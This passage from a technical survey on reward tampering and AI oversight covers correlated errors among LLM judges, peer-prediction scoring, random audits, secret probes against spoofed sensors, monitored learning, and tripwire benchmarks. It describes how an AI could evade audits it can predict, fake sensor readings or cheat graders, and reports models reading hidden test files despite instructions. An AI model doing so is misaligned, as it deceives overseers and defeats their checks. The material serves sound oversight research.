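Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models with a different measure:

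similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each get 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions right. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 82 per cent, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they actually agree on 91 per cent, the similarity is 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to each option.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge the answers of 39 others. Even after adjusting for accuracy, they found that judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. For example, a Qwen model accepted 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers but only 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model got more right on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51 per cent against 41). A reward from such a judge would reinforce mistakes that the judge and the policy shared.

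### The effective number of judges

Statisticians have a formula for the number of independent judges that would give an average as reliable as n judges with correlated errors:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

In Kohli's panel, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges counted as only 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent judges. At the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would count as only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

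The nine judges had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single judge 71.8 per cent. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 per cent as a panel. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11 per cent of that gap, even when Kohli gave them the correct answers. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, but they all gave the same wrong answer to 29 of the 1,000 items.

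In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each judge had to pick the better of two answers.

| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy of a judge | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
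| Those three and three Gemini models | 6 | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All of the above | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models come from different companies, but their errors were the most alike. At an error rate of 8 per cent, a correlation of 0.56 means that when one judge is wrong, a second judge is also wrong about 60 per cent of the time.

Adding the small models to the six larger ones doubled the panel's effective number, because large and small models rarely failed on the same items. But a majority vote of the three leading models alone was the most accurate. The effective number describes how much information the panel loses to shared errors, and Hossain and colleagues warn that it does not predict the majority's accuracy. On a second dataset, where the leading models lost most of their advantage, the mixed panel did best.

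A low correlation can also mislead. When Hossain and colleagues concentrated errors in fewer judges, the measured correlation could fall even as the majority became less reliable.

It is still unclear why models share so many errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and suggested overlapping training data and similar human-feedback training and architecture as possible causes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) emphasized preference training, and also found that ten copies of one model were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. However, when Hossain and colleagues trained three small models with reinforcement learning, the correlation between their errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153.

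Part of the correlation may come from the labels. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language models and a different type of judging model. It lists shared training, unstated conventions and disagreement among human raters as possible explanations. If the raters followed an unwritten rule, every judge would appear to make the same mistake.

Some AI judges do miss different faults. In *C2-Faith* (2026), GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini looked for faulty steps in chains of reasoning, and their misses overlapped so little that combining them might detect more than 98 per cent of the faults. Combining them would also produce more false alarms, since DeepSeek-V3.1 alone flagged 29.6 per cent of the sound chains. A developer therefore has to measure how strongly its own judges' errors correlate on the task at hand.

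Even a low correlation between judges on ordinary answers may not last once training begins. Eisenstein and colleagues found that training a policy against one reward model made reward models disagree more about its answers, as we would expect if the policy exploits faults that only that model has. Using an ensemble reduces the reward for exploiting those faults, but the policy can still exploit faults that the models share.

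### Paying judges to agree

The judges considered so far make mistakes but report what they find. If developers also train them without access to the truth, they might reward the judges for agreeing with each other.

Suppose two judges label answers "good" or "bad". Half the answers are good, and each judge is right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the other. If both report honestly, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

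0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

If both judges ignore the answers and always report "good", they agree every time. With a reward of 1 for each agreement, they therefore receive 1 on average, while honest judges receive 0.68. Honesty is still an equilibrium, meaning that neither judge gains by changing its behaviour alone. A judge that finds an answer good has a 68 per cent chance of matching the other judge's report if it says so and a 32 per cent chance if it doesn't. But always reporting "good" is also an equilibrium, with a higher average reward.

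If 90 per cent of the answers are good, honesty is no longer an equilibrium. A judge that finds an answer bad is probably mistaken, and the other judge will report "good" with probability 0.62, so the first judge does better by reporting "good" too.

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser solved this last problem in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005), which introduced peer prediction. Their method turns each judge's report into a forecast of the other judge's report, and pays the judge according to the forecast's accuracy. In the example with 90 per cent good answers, the forecast probability that the other judge will report "good" is 0.78 if the first judge reports "good" and 0.62 if the first judge reports "bad".

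One suitable reward is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the other judge's actual report. On average, this is highest when the forecast matches the judge's real belief. A judge that finds an answer bad expects −0.67 for reporting "bad" and −0.74 for reporting "good", so honesty is an equilibrium again. But the developer has to know the share of good answers and the judges' error rates to calculate the forecasts. Both judges also still get a higher reward if they always report "good", at −0.24 compared with an average of −0.56 for honest reports.

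### Paying for information

Better mechanisms remove most of that advantage by subtracting what anyone could have predicted without the report. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a mechanism of this kind on language models. A model in the role of "expert" predicts one participant's answer twice, once with and once without seeing another participant's answer. The second participant earns

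score = log P(first answer, given the second) − log P(first answer)

In the example where half the answers are good, honest judges earn an average of

0.68 × log(0.68/0.5) + 0.32 × log(0.32/0.5) ≈ 0.066

If both judges always report "good" and the expert has come to expect this, both probabilities are 1 and the score is 0. If the expert still expected honest reports, the score would be log(0.68/0.5) ≈ 0.31 each time, more than four times the score for honest reporting. The mechanism therefore also rewards the expert for accurate forecasts, although Qiu and colleagues did not use that reward in their experiments.

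The Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec proposed in 2004, gets its baseline from the judges. Each judge gives an answer and also predicts how the others will answer. An answer's score is the logarithm of its actual share divided by its average predicted share, so the highest scores go to answers that are more common than the panel expected.

Suppose a large panel judges answers, 90 per cent of which are good. Judges that find an answer good expect 22 per cent of the panel to report "bad", while judges that find it bad expect 38 per cent. If the answer is bad, 80 per cent report "bad", far more than either group predicted, so that report earns a high score. If all judges always report "good" and expect the others to do the same, the actual and predicted shares are equal and the score is log 1 = 0.

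Qiu and colleagues restate a theorem that honesty is an equilibrium of their mechanism and that no other equilibrium scores higher, though another may score the same. If both judges swapped the words "good" and "bad", each report would predict the other just as well, and the score would again be 0.066. This is much like the twin worlds in the No Free Lunch theorem, since the pattern of agreement is the same in both cases.

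Shared habits are a more practical problem. Suppose half the answers are lists, format is unrelated to quality, and both judges recognise lists perfectly. If they report "good" for lists and "bad" for everything else, each report predicts the other exactly. Their score is then log(1/0.5) ≈ 0.69, about ten times what they get by judging quality. The theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes that each participant has only one private answer to report or distort, and no second feature, such as format, on which the judges could coordinate.

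The theorem also assumes that all participants and experts start with the same probabilities for one another's answers. Qiu and colleagues prove a second result without this assumption, but it requires a large pool whose members' starting probabilities are independent draws from one distribution. With four possible answers and moderate values for the other constants (I0 + L0 = 2, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05), their bound requires about 1,470 participants and as many experts. Far fewer may be enough in practice. Their main training experiment used four participants and one expert.

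### Peer prediction on language models

For that experiment, Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then scored free-form answers from four copies of a similar model, one of which had instructions to deceive. Training the damaged model to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones restored most of its lost accuracy. The scores came from an expert with only 135 million parameters, but they worked better than direct verdicts from a judge with 7 billion.

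They explain that a weak expert, which can't solve the problem itself, needs the participant's answer to predict anyone else's, so an honest answer helps it a lot and a deceptive one misleads it. An expert that can solve the problem needs the answer less, so its predictions depend less on whether the answer is honest.

A simpler alternative is to check whether reports are consistent. If a judge prefers answer A when A comes first and answer B when B comes first, it has made at least one mistake, and we can tell this without knowing which answer is better. However, a judge biased toward answers formatted as lists can pass the check, because it picks the list in either order.

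Qiu and colleagues compared peer prediction with a consistency method and with direct judging, by correlating each method's scores with whether the answers were correct:

| Size of expert or judge (parameters) | Peer prediction | Consistency | Direct judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 500 million | 0.19 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

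All the correlations are low, partly because they compare a continuous score with a yes-or-no outcome, but peer prediction was best with the two smaller experts and favoured wrong answers with the two larger ones. A developer therefore has to choose the right size of expert, and Qiu and colleagues recommend doing so using tasks with known answers.

How well the method works also depends on how many participants are deceptive. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest answers scored higher when one participant was deceptive, but deceptive answers scored higher when two or three were. A much smaller expert did better, with mixed results only when three of the four were deceptive. The theorems cover a participant that deceives alone, and Qiu and colleagues leave collusion as an open problem. They did test a model that ordinary training on human feedback had taught to mislead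 people, and small experts again did well. But none of the participants had been trained for many rounds against the peer-prediction score, which is when we would expect them to learn a shared habit that scores higher than honesty.

The correlation between average score and accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where less accurate answers tended to score higher.

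## How much can a few trusted checks achieve?

A few trusted checks can make the true reward learnable and remove the incentive to tamper, but only for the cases they cover, and only while the system can neither influence nor foresee them. A trusted check is a measurement that the system cannot influence and that is available only for some cases. For the vault, it might be a jeweller who occasionally examines the diamond by hand. Majority votes and peer prediction compare readings with one another, so both can miss an error that all the readings share. The jeweller can catch such an error by comparing the readings with the diamond itself.

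### One safe vantage point

The No Free Lunch theorem depends on a twin world in which every true reward is reversed but every reading stays the same. One place with trustworthy readings is enough to tell the two worlds apart. Suppose the robot that guards the two rooms can visit an office where the designers have made sure that its readings are correct, and can learn there what the right-hand room is worth. If the diamond is in that room, the office reading is 1. In the twin world the room is empty, so the office reading is 0.

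This is why Theorem 19 by Everitt and colleagues holds with a single safe observer in place of a majority. If the office gives a view of every room, the designers need no limit on the number of corrupt states, and every camera in the vault could give false readings.

Safe states have to give information about the doubtful ones, and the safe states in Theorem 16 did not. Similarly, the system that learned by watching a person could be misled because nothing the person did in the safe state could show which state they preferred.

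Everitt and colleagues regard semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which a person occasionally gives the system a careful evaluation of some situation, as a practical version of the office. The system could receive these evaluations in the laboratory, and they could concern any situation. For example, a household robot in the kitchen could ask for an evaluation of standing in the shower.

A sound laboratory protects the evaluation on its way to the robot, but the evaluation can still be wrong. If the vault's owners sit in the laboratory and judge a recording from the compromised camera, however carefully, they will send the robot a wrong answer. The evaluator therefore needs a way, like the jeweller's, to learn the truth without relying on the vault's sensors.

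### Learning when most rewards are missing

Careful evaluation takes a lot of work, so most of what the system does will go unchecked. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) studies how a system should learn when it sees its reward only some of the time. In the paper's example, a household robot gets feedback on its chores from its owner and from sensors in the home, but the owner goes out and the sensors do not cover every room. If the robot spills water while nobody is watching, it gets no feedback, although the spill is just as bad.

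They add a second process, the monitor, to the usual description of states, actions and rewards. The monitor decides whether the system sees the reward for its last action or a blank. It has states of its own, such as whether the owner is at home, and the system may be able to change them by asking for attention or pressing a button. Being watched can also carry a cost. The system's task is to maximise

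true reward + reward or cost of monitoring

whether or not it sees the true reward.

The difficulty is deciding how to interpret a missing reward reading. In one example, a system moves between three places, A, B and C. Moving between A and B earns 2 in one direction and loses 10 in the other. Moving between B and C earns 1 in one direction and loses 1 in the other. On each move, the system can choose whether to be monitored, without penalty.

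| Round trip | True total | Apparent total if a blank counts as 0 | Apparent total if the monitor cuts all rewards to between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | −8 | 2 | 0 |
| B and C | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A system that treats a blank as 0 requests monitoring only when it expects a good result, and it ends up choosing the worse trip. The monitor in the last column never leaves a blank, but it distorts large numbers, so the two trips look equal.

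Parisi and colleagues tested five learning methods on small grids with a goal worth 1 and, in two of the grids, penalty squares worth −10. The method that treated missing rewards as 0 walked over the penalty squares with monitoring off. Another method skipped every update that lacked a reward, and it learned to navigate only while monitoring was on. In the grid where a button controlled the monitor, it moved at random whenever the monitor was off.

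The method that succeeded in all three grids kept a table of the average reward it had seen for each action in each square, and used that average whenever the reading was blank. The table did not record whether anyone was watching, so a penalty square that gave −10 when observed counted as −10 at all times. A robot that learns this way has nothing to gain from switching off a camera or waiting for its owner to leave, because a missing reading does not change its estimate of the penalty.

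This method provably finds the best policy if three conditions hold. The system must be able to get from any situation to any other. It must be able to see the reward for every action in every situation at some point, though not every time. The monitor must also be truthful, meaning it shows either the true reward or a blank. A photograph taped over the camera's lens breaks this last condition because the camera then gives a false reading. The result therefore covers systems that can avoid being observed, but not those that can make their sensors give false readings.

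Seeing every reward at least sometimes can also take a long time. With noisy rewards, a learner that always saw its reward reached the best policy up to twice as fast in these small grids as one that didn't always see it. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) studies harder cases in which rewards become visible only after a sequence of actions, such as walking to a button and pressing it.

### Choosing from a short list

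False readings are harder to recognise than blanks. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) study this problem in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, where most of a learner's data may be false and nothing marks which points are genuine. They assume that a share α of the points are drawn independently from the distribution the learner wants to know about, and that an adversary may choose all the rest after seeing the genuine ones.

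If α is one half, the false data may be an exact copy of the honest data shifted to one side, and no method can determine which half is real. This is the twin problem again, with only two candidates. The researchers show that a learner can often produce a short list of roughly 1/α answers, at least one of which is close to the truth, and they call this list-decodable learning. It works because false data that resemble the honest data can shift the answer only slightly, while false data that differ a great deal form a separate cluster, which gets its own place on the list.

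A small amount of verified data is then enough to pick the right candidate. The number of verified points needed grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates. Charikar and colleagues call this combination semi-verified learning.

Suppose a developer wants to know how people on average rate 10,000 outcomes, and only a quarter of the raters are honest. The list would have about four entries. One trusted person could also supply ratings directly, but people differ. If σ is the typical spread of honest ratings on one outcome, a single person's 10,000 ratings lie at a distance of about

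σ × √10,000 = 100σ

from the average. The best entry on the list lies within a constant multiple of

σ × √(log(2/α)/α) ≈ 2.9σ

The theorem does not specify the constant, but the second distance does not grow with the number of outcomes. The untrusted raters provide the precision, and the trusted person only has to identify which of the four entries is honest.

This guarantee requires the developer to know a lower limit on the honest share α, which determines how long the list must be. The honest points must be independent draws from the same distribution as the verified ones, and their spread must be limited in every direction. Estimating d quantities also requires at least d/α data points, which means 40,000 raters in the example. If α is at least 0.51, the method gives a single answer and needs no verified data.

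The guarantee is also much weaker for some tasks. Charikar and colleagues note that it is almost useless for learning a simple rule that sorts examples into two classes, which is close to what a reward model does when it separates good answers from bad. Their theorem limits the extra error to a constant times 1/√α, and 1/√α alone is more than 1, while a rule that gives every example an even chance has an error of only 0.69 on the same scale. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) reports that earlier methods produced inaccurate lists even when estimating averages, so the answer picked from the list could be far off. The best achievable accuracy was still an open question.

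Tampering lowers the honest share, α. If the photograph covers the lens every night, α is zero for that camera and the list could be endless. Even if α starts high, it may fall as training moves the policy towards producing false readings.

### The arithmetic of random audits

Trusted checks can also deter tampering. Suppose honest work earns h, tampering earns 1 if nobody detects it, and the system loses F if somebody does. With a chance p of detection, tampering earns on average

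(1 − p) × 1 − p × F = 1 − p(1 + F)

It stops paying when this falls to h, that is, when

p = (1 − h)/(1 + F)

For h = 0.6, the required chance of detection is 0.4 if a caught system only loses its reward (F = 0), and 0.1 if it also loses a further 3 (F = 3). With the larger penalty, a jeweller who visits on a randomly chosen tenth of nights would be enough.

The chance of detection is the share of cases audited multiplied by the chance that an audit recognises the tampering. This table gives the share that the owners must audit when h is 0.6:

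| Penalty F | Audit always recognises tampering | Recognises half | Recognises one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 80% | Impossible |
| 3 | 10% | 20% | 100% |
| 9 | 4% | 8% | 40% |
| 39 | 1% | 2% | 10% |

The table assumes that the system cannot tamper with the audits, even where a high penalty seems to make very few of them necessary. If the AI can hand the jeweller a convincing fake or bribe him, the chance of recognition drops to zero, and so does p. Auditing every night would then deter nothing. The penalty F needs the same protection, because a system that can overwrite the register holding its reward loses nothing when the jeweller reports it.

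False accusations weaken the deterrent too, because they lower the value of honest work. With F = 3, an audit that condemns 5 per cent of honest work has to cover 10.5 per cent of cases instead of 10. If it condemns half of honest work, it has to cover about 18 per cent.

The formula describes a system that weighs average rewards, or a training process that follows them. Real training methods turn rewards into updates in more complicated ways. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) examines GRPO, a method in which a language model writes a group of answers to each question and learns from how each answer's reward compares with the group's average. If a pass scores 1 and a fail scores 0, a passing answer in a group of eight is 0.875 above the average when it is the only one to pass, but only 0.125 above when seven pass. Training therefore reinforces a cheating answer most strongly on hard questions,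 where almost no other answer passes.

The researchers trained models on programming problems with a weak test that the model could cheat and a limited number of stronger checks. When they used the stronger checks on the groups of answers with the fewest passes, cheating fell almost to zero within about ten steps in all three runs. When they checked groups in random order, 36 to 52 per cent of answers were still cheating late in training, even though this took about twice as many checks. Checking single passing answers at random left 46 to 56 per cent of answers cheating.

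The size of the penalty mattered as much. Suppose the only passing answer in a group of eight is a cheat, and the auditor changes its reward from 1 to 0. All eight answers then have the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the group. If the auditor changes the reward to −1 instead, the cheat scores below the honest failures and training pushes against it. When cheats were reset only to 0, auditing the groups with the fewest passes was no better than auditing groups at random. This agrees with the formula. On questions too hard for honest work, h is close to 0, so with F = 0 the required chance of detection is close to 1.

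A developer can also use trusted checks before training begins, to test the checker instead of the policy. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built tasks whose true reward they could compute exactly, degraded the checker in seven realistic ways and trained models against each version. They used an audit of the checker's errors and a short pilot run, which measured how often its reward reached the maximum, to predict which kind of failure would follow. The pilot run may be important to that prediction, because Egashira and colleagues had found that a checker's initial error rate alone did not predict how training would end. Most developers have no exact reward to compare with, and would have to rely on however many trusted cases they could obtain.

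### Secret probes

Audits need someone who can find out what really happened, but in certain physical systems the owners can detect false sensor readings even when no sensor can be trusted. In 2010, the Stuxnet worm made centrifuges in an Iranian uranium plant spin until they broke apart. Before each attack, it recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values, then replayed them in a loop so that operators in the control room saw nothing wrong. *Dynamic Watermarking* (Satchidanandan and Kumar, 2016) develops a defence against this and more sophisticated deception.

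Suppose a heater keeps the vault at a steady temperature, and a thermometer that may be lying reports to it. The temperature, measured from its target, follows

next temperature = a × temperature + b × heating + disturbance

where a and b are known numbers and the disturbance is random. If the heater follows a known rule, a lying thermometer can work out the heating from its own past reports. It can then simulate a room that does not exist, and its reports will look perfectly normal.

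To defend itself, the heater adds a small random amount, called the probe, to the heating at each step and keeps its value secret. An honest thermometer's reports will include the probe's effect on the temperature. From each report, the heater subtracts the temperature predicted by the previous report and the planned heating. The remainder should be the probe's effect plus the disturbance. If b is 1 and the probe and disturbance each have a variance of 1, the remainder should have a variance of 2, falling to 1 once the heater also subtracts the probe.

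| What the thermometer reports | Variance of the remainder (should be 2) | After subtracting the probe (should be 1) |
|---|---|---|
| The true temperature | 2 | 1 |
| A simulation without a probe | 1 | 2 |
| A simulation with an invented probe | 2 | 3 |
| The true fluctuations with the sign reversed | 2 | 5 |

Each false report fails at least one test. The false report in the last row resembles the inverted camera in the twin world, which passive observation could not expose. The heater's probe exposes this report because the direction of its push is known.

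Satchidanandan and Kumar prove that any sensor that passes both tests forever can add only distortions whose average square is zero. The thermometer measures only the sum of the probe and the disturbance, so it cannot misreport the disturbance without also changing the trace of the probe, which the heater would detect. The theorem holds for suitable systems with several sensors, even if all of them are compromised and coordinate their false readings, whereas Fawzi and colleagues' threshold requires a majority of honest sensors.

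Very little has to stay secret. The liar may know the control rule, the values of a and b, and the distribution from which the heater draws the probe. Only the actual values drawn must remain private. Several other things have to be trustworthy, though:

- the heater, which must apply the probe it claims to apply and run the tests honestly
- the source of its random numbers
- the network, which must deliver messages unaltered and identify the sender
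- the model of how the room responds.

The proof covers linear systems with random disturbances of a known kind, and the tests give certainty only in the limit of infinite time. In practice, the owners choose how long to wait and how many false alarms to accept. A stronger probe shortens the wait but disturbs the room more. *Detecting Generalized Replay Attacks via Time-Varying Dynamic Watermarking* (2019) extends the method to systems whose behaviour changes over time, such as self-driving cars.

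Applying this to the vault's AI is harder, because the AI operates the heater and all the other actuators. The owners would need at least one device that it cannot command or inspect. The probe must also act on the diamond itself. If the owners flash a lamp at secret moments, an AI that can see the real light level could brighten a fake picture to match, and the camera feed would pass the test even if the diamond were gone. A better probe would shine light through the stone from a secret angle and check how the light bends, since the AI would need either a diamond or a very good model of one to reproduce the result in time.

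### Checks the system can see coming

Secrecy matters for ordinary audits too. If the jeweller always comes on Mondays, the AI can guard the diamond on Mondays and tape up the photograph on the other nights. Even an imperfect clue can undo an audit scheme. Suppose the jeweller comes on a random 10 per cent of nights, which is just enough when F is 3. On 80 per cent of those nights, his car shows up early on an outside camera, while a similar car appears on 5 per cent of other nights. When the AI sees no car, the chance of a visit is

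0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 0.023

This is less than a quarter of what is needed to deter the AI, so the AI gains by tampering whenever no car appears. The owners would have to raise the penalty from 3 to about 16.5 to deter it despite the clue.

Checks of computer programs are easier to keep unpredictable, because the developer can choose the test inputs after the model has submitted its code. The function that doubles its first input passed the tests 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. If the developer instead draws two numbers at random from 0 to 99, the function gives the right sum only when they are equal, which has a one in a hundred chance of happening. Its chance of passing five such tests is one in ten billion. But this works only because the developer can calculate the right sum for any inputs without relying on the model's code.

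### Cases nobody checks

Trusted checks tend to cover the easiest cases to check. A developer can verify a short program or a sum, but perhaps not a research plan or the safety of a large system. If the AI can recognise the uncheckable cases, its chance of detection there is zero, whatever the average audit rate. Theorem 19 accounts for this by requiring its condition to hold for every state.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows the effect of coverage in a small simulation. At the start, 30 per cent of the answers the checker accepted were cheats. As training went on, the checker accepted more answers, but a growing share were cheats, and eventually the number of correct answers fell. The researchers then added audits that could recognise only a fixed set of cheats. The more of the cheats this set covered at the start, the less cheating remained at the end.

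Another approach is to estimate the reward of unchecked cases from similar checked ones. Parisi and colleagues describe a robot whose owner can watch it wash the dishes, but nobody can ever watch it water the plants. The robot could learn from washing the dishes that spilling water is bad, and apply that when watering the plants. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) replaces the table of rewards with a learned function that can make such estimates.

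This is a reasonable bet when spilled water does the same damage in both places, but a poor one if the unchecked cases differ in the respect that makes them hard to check. A system might also learn the rule "avoid spills that someone could notice", which fits every checked case as well as "avoid spills" does. The discussion of getting systems to report tampering covers whether correct feedback on easy cases carries over to hard ones.

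### Truth that arrives too late

Some facts come out in time without anyone's auditing them. The owners will learn whether the diamond was real when they try to sell it, and a bridge design proves itself over decades. Such evidence is hard to fake, but the delay weakens its effect on a system that values later rewards less. Suppose the system multiplies the value of a reward by 0.99 for each step of delay. With h = 0.6 and F = 3, and with both the loss of the reward and the penalty coming later, the required chance of detection becomes

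0.4 / (4 × 0.99^delay)

Deterring the system requires a detection chance of 0.1 if the penalty is immediate and 0.27 if it comes 100 steps later. For a delay of 300 steps, the formula gives a value above 2, so even certain detection would not deter the system. A far-sighted system cares more about late penalties, but it also has more reason to invest in preventing them.

The evidence may also disappear. Parisi and colleagues mention that the spilled water might dry before the owner comes home, or that the robot might learn to spill it only where nobody will look.

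A trusted check can still limit repeatable losses even if its results arrive late. If each night of tampering has a 10 per cent chance of being detected, and the result takes 30 days to arrive, the owners should expect about 40 nights of tampering before they can correct the system. That is tolerable for a minor fault, but the check does not help if the AI lets a thief take the diamond on the first night.

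The positive results assume that no mistake is irreversible. Everitt and colleagues require that the system can travel between any two states, so it can never get stuck in one. Parisi and colleagues require much the same, and in their proof the system visits every state repeatedly, including the bad ones. Their successful learner knew about the penalty squares because it had stepped on them under observation. An AI guarding a diamond in a vault could not learn this way, because the owners cannot let it lose the diamond several times to learn how bad that is.

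*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Taylor and Bowling, 2025) presents a method that can handle rewards nobody can ever observe. It converges on a policy that does as well as possible in the worst case, which generally means avoiding actions whose results are never observed, including any that are harmless or good. The system must still recognise when a result is missing. If it is shown a convincing photograph of a diamond, it receives a false result instead of a missing one, so it has no warning that anything is wrong.

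## Can an adversary built into the reward find the errors first?

An adversary can find many of a reward's errors before the trained system exploits them, but this helps only if somebody can recognise them as errors. The main advantage is that the vault's owners can look for faults early, in rehearsals, where a failure does little harm.

### A reward that looks for its own faults

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a learning system as having an adversarial relationship with its reward function, because the system gains by exploiting any error that raises its score. An ordinary reward function stays fixed while the system looks for these errors. The paper suggests turning the reward function into an agent that searches for scenarios the system rates highly but a person would label as bad. This resembles a generative adversarial network, in which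 one network produces fake images and another learns to detect them. For the vault, a second AI would look for plans that end with a picture of a diamond but no diamond, and the owners would mark those plans as failures.

Amodei and colleagues add that the checking agent must be "more powerful (in a somewhat subtle sense)" than the system it checks, but they don't define that sense. The checker probably has to be better than the system at finding faults in the camera, and find them sooner, but it doesn't have to be better at guarding diamonds.

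*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) describes an early version of the idea. A program generates imaginary sequences of events, and a user scores each step. The scores train a reward model, which later trains the agent. The vault's owners could give a low score to "the AI tapes a photograph over the lens" even if it had never happened.

Improving the reward model protects only part of the process that turns an outcome into a reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* notes that a better model can in principle solve gaming, whereas tampering bypasses or changes the model. The adversary therefore has to attack the cables and the scoring program as well as the picture the reward model receives.

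### Hiding the reward and planting tripwires

Amodei and colleagues also suggest adversarial blinding, which would prevent the system from understanding how its reward is produced. Training would penalise any information about the reward process in the system's internal state. The vault's AI would then guard the diamond without knowing that a camera determines its score.

Developers already use a simpler form of concealment. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on models that work through a computer's command line, describes isolating each task so that the model cannot reach hidden evaluation data. But a hidden grader can still have errors that a model can exploit. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) examined 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks and found that leading models could cheat the grader in 323 of them (16 per cent) without access to its source code.

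Concealment also does little to prevent cheating that a policy finds by chance and training reinforces, since such cheating requires no plan. If concealment were complete, the AI would know nothing about the camera and so could not protect it from a burglar.

A tripwire is a plausible weakness that developers plant and monitor so that they can stop a system that exploits it. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) gave each of 89 command-line tasks a folder containing the reference solution and the tests, and recorded every access to those files. With no warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened at least one of the files in 34.5 per cent of tasks. A general warning to avoid unintended solutions cut this to 15.9 per cent, and an instruction not to access solutions or tests cut it to zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 47.7 to 59.8 per cent with the general warning, and was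 still 16.3 per cent when the instructions named the folder and forbade reading it.

Some of the cases without a warning are arguably not cheating. In one, Claude Opus 5 read the file, reported this at the end and offered to redo the work without it. Each alarm records a real access, but the absence of alarms is weak evidence of honesty because an agent can cheat by another route. Roth and colleagues compared four models on a different benchmark whose tests contradict the task, so a model can pass only by writing code for the faulty tests. GLM-5.2 cheated least there, although it had set off the tripwires most often.

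Amodei and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable system might recognise a tripwire and avoid it while doing subtler harm. Training could accidentally teach this if setting off the tripwire lowered the reward. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) therefore excludes its tripwire prompts from the reward calculation. These prompts invite a model to copy a placeholder instead of writing real content, which lets developers measure how often it cheats without giving it feedback about the prompts.

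### A training loop in five steps

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes an automatic search for errors in reward models. The adversary is a language model that attacks a target reward model, while a second reward model serves as a reference. Both reward models' scores are scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

1. The adversary answers a question. If the target scores the answer above the average for ordinary answers to that question, the adversary earns the target's score minus λ times the reference's score, with λ around 10. Otherwise it earns less than any answer that passes this threshold. Reinforcement learning then makes high-earning answers more likely.
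2. The researchers keep the answers that the target rates above average and on which the two models disagree unusually strongly.
3. They pair each of these with an ordinary answer to the same question and label the ordinary answer as better.
4. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the human comparisons and train a new reward model from scratch.
5. They attack the new model and repeat the process. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded.

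No person labels the new pairs. The rule assumes that an answer is bad if one model likes it and the other strongly dislikes it. This invented example shows what the adversary earns when λ is 10:

| Answer | Target's score | Reference's score | Adversary's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1 | 1 | −9 |
| Gibberish that fools the target | 1.5 | −3 | 31.5 |
| Bad, but fools both models | 3 | 3 | −27 |

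The adversary gets the least reward for an answer that fools both models, so its training steers it away from errors the models share. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss bad answers that every reward model rates highly, which is also the main weakness of ensembles.

The errors it did find were mostly real. Four people compared the attacks with ordinary answers, without knowing which method produced each attack. They confirmed 100 per cent of the attacks on one leading reward model, 83 per cent on another and 79 per cent on a third. One of these models gave high scores to answers that just repeated the question, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and another to answers without punctuation.

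Policies trained on the corrected reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained on ordinary ones. Their best quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that training took longer to go wrong. The whole procedure used 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the results worse, possibly because the attacks were too similar. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) also found that adversarially trained reward models were harder to exploit, but stronger adversarial training did not significantly improve the quality of the policies any further.

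### Auditing the policy during training

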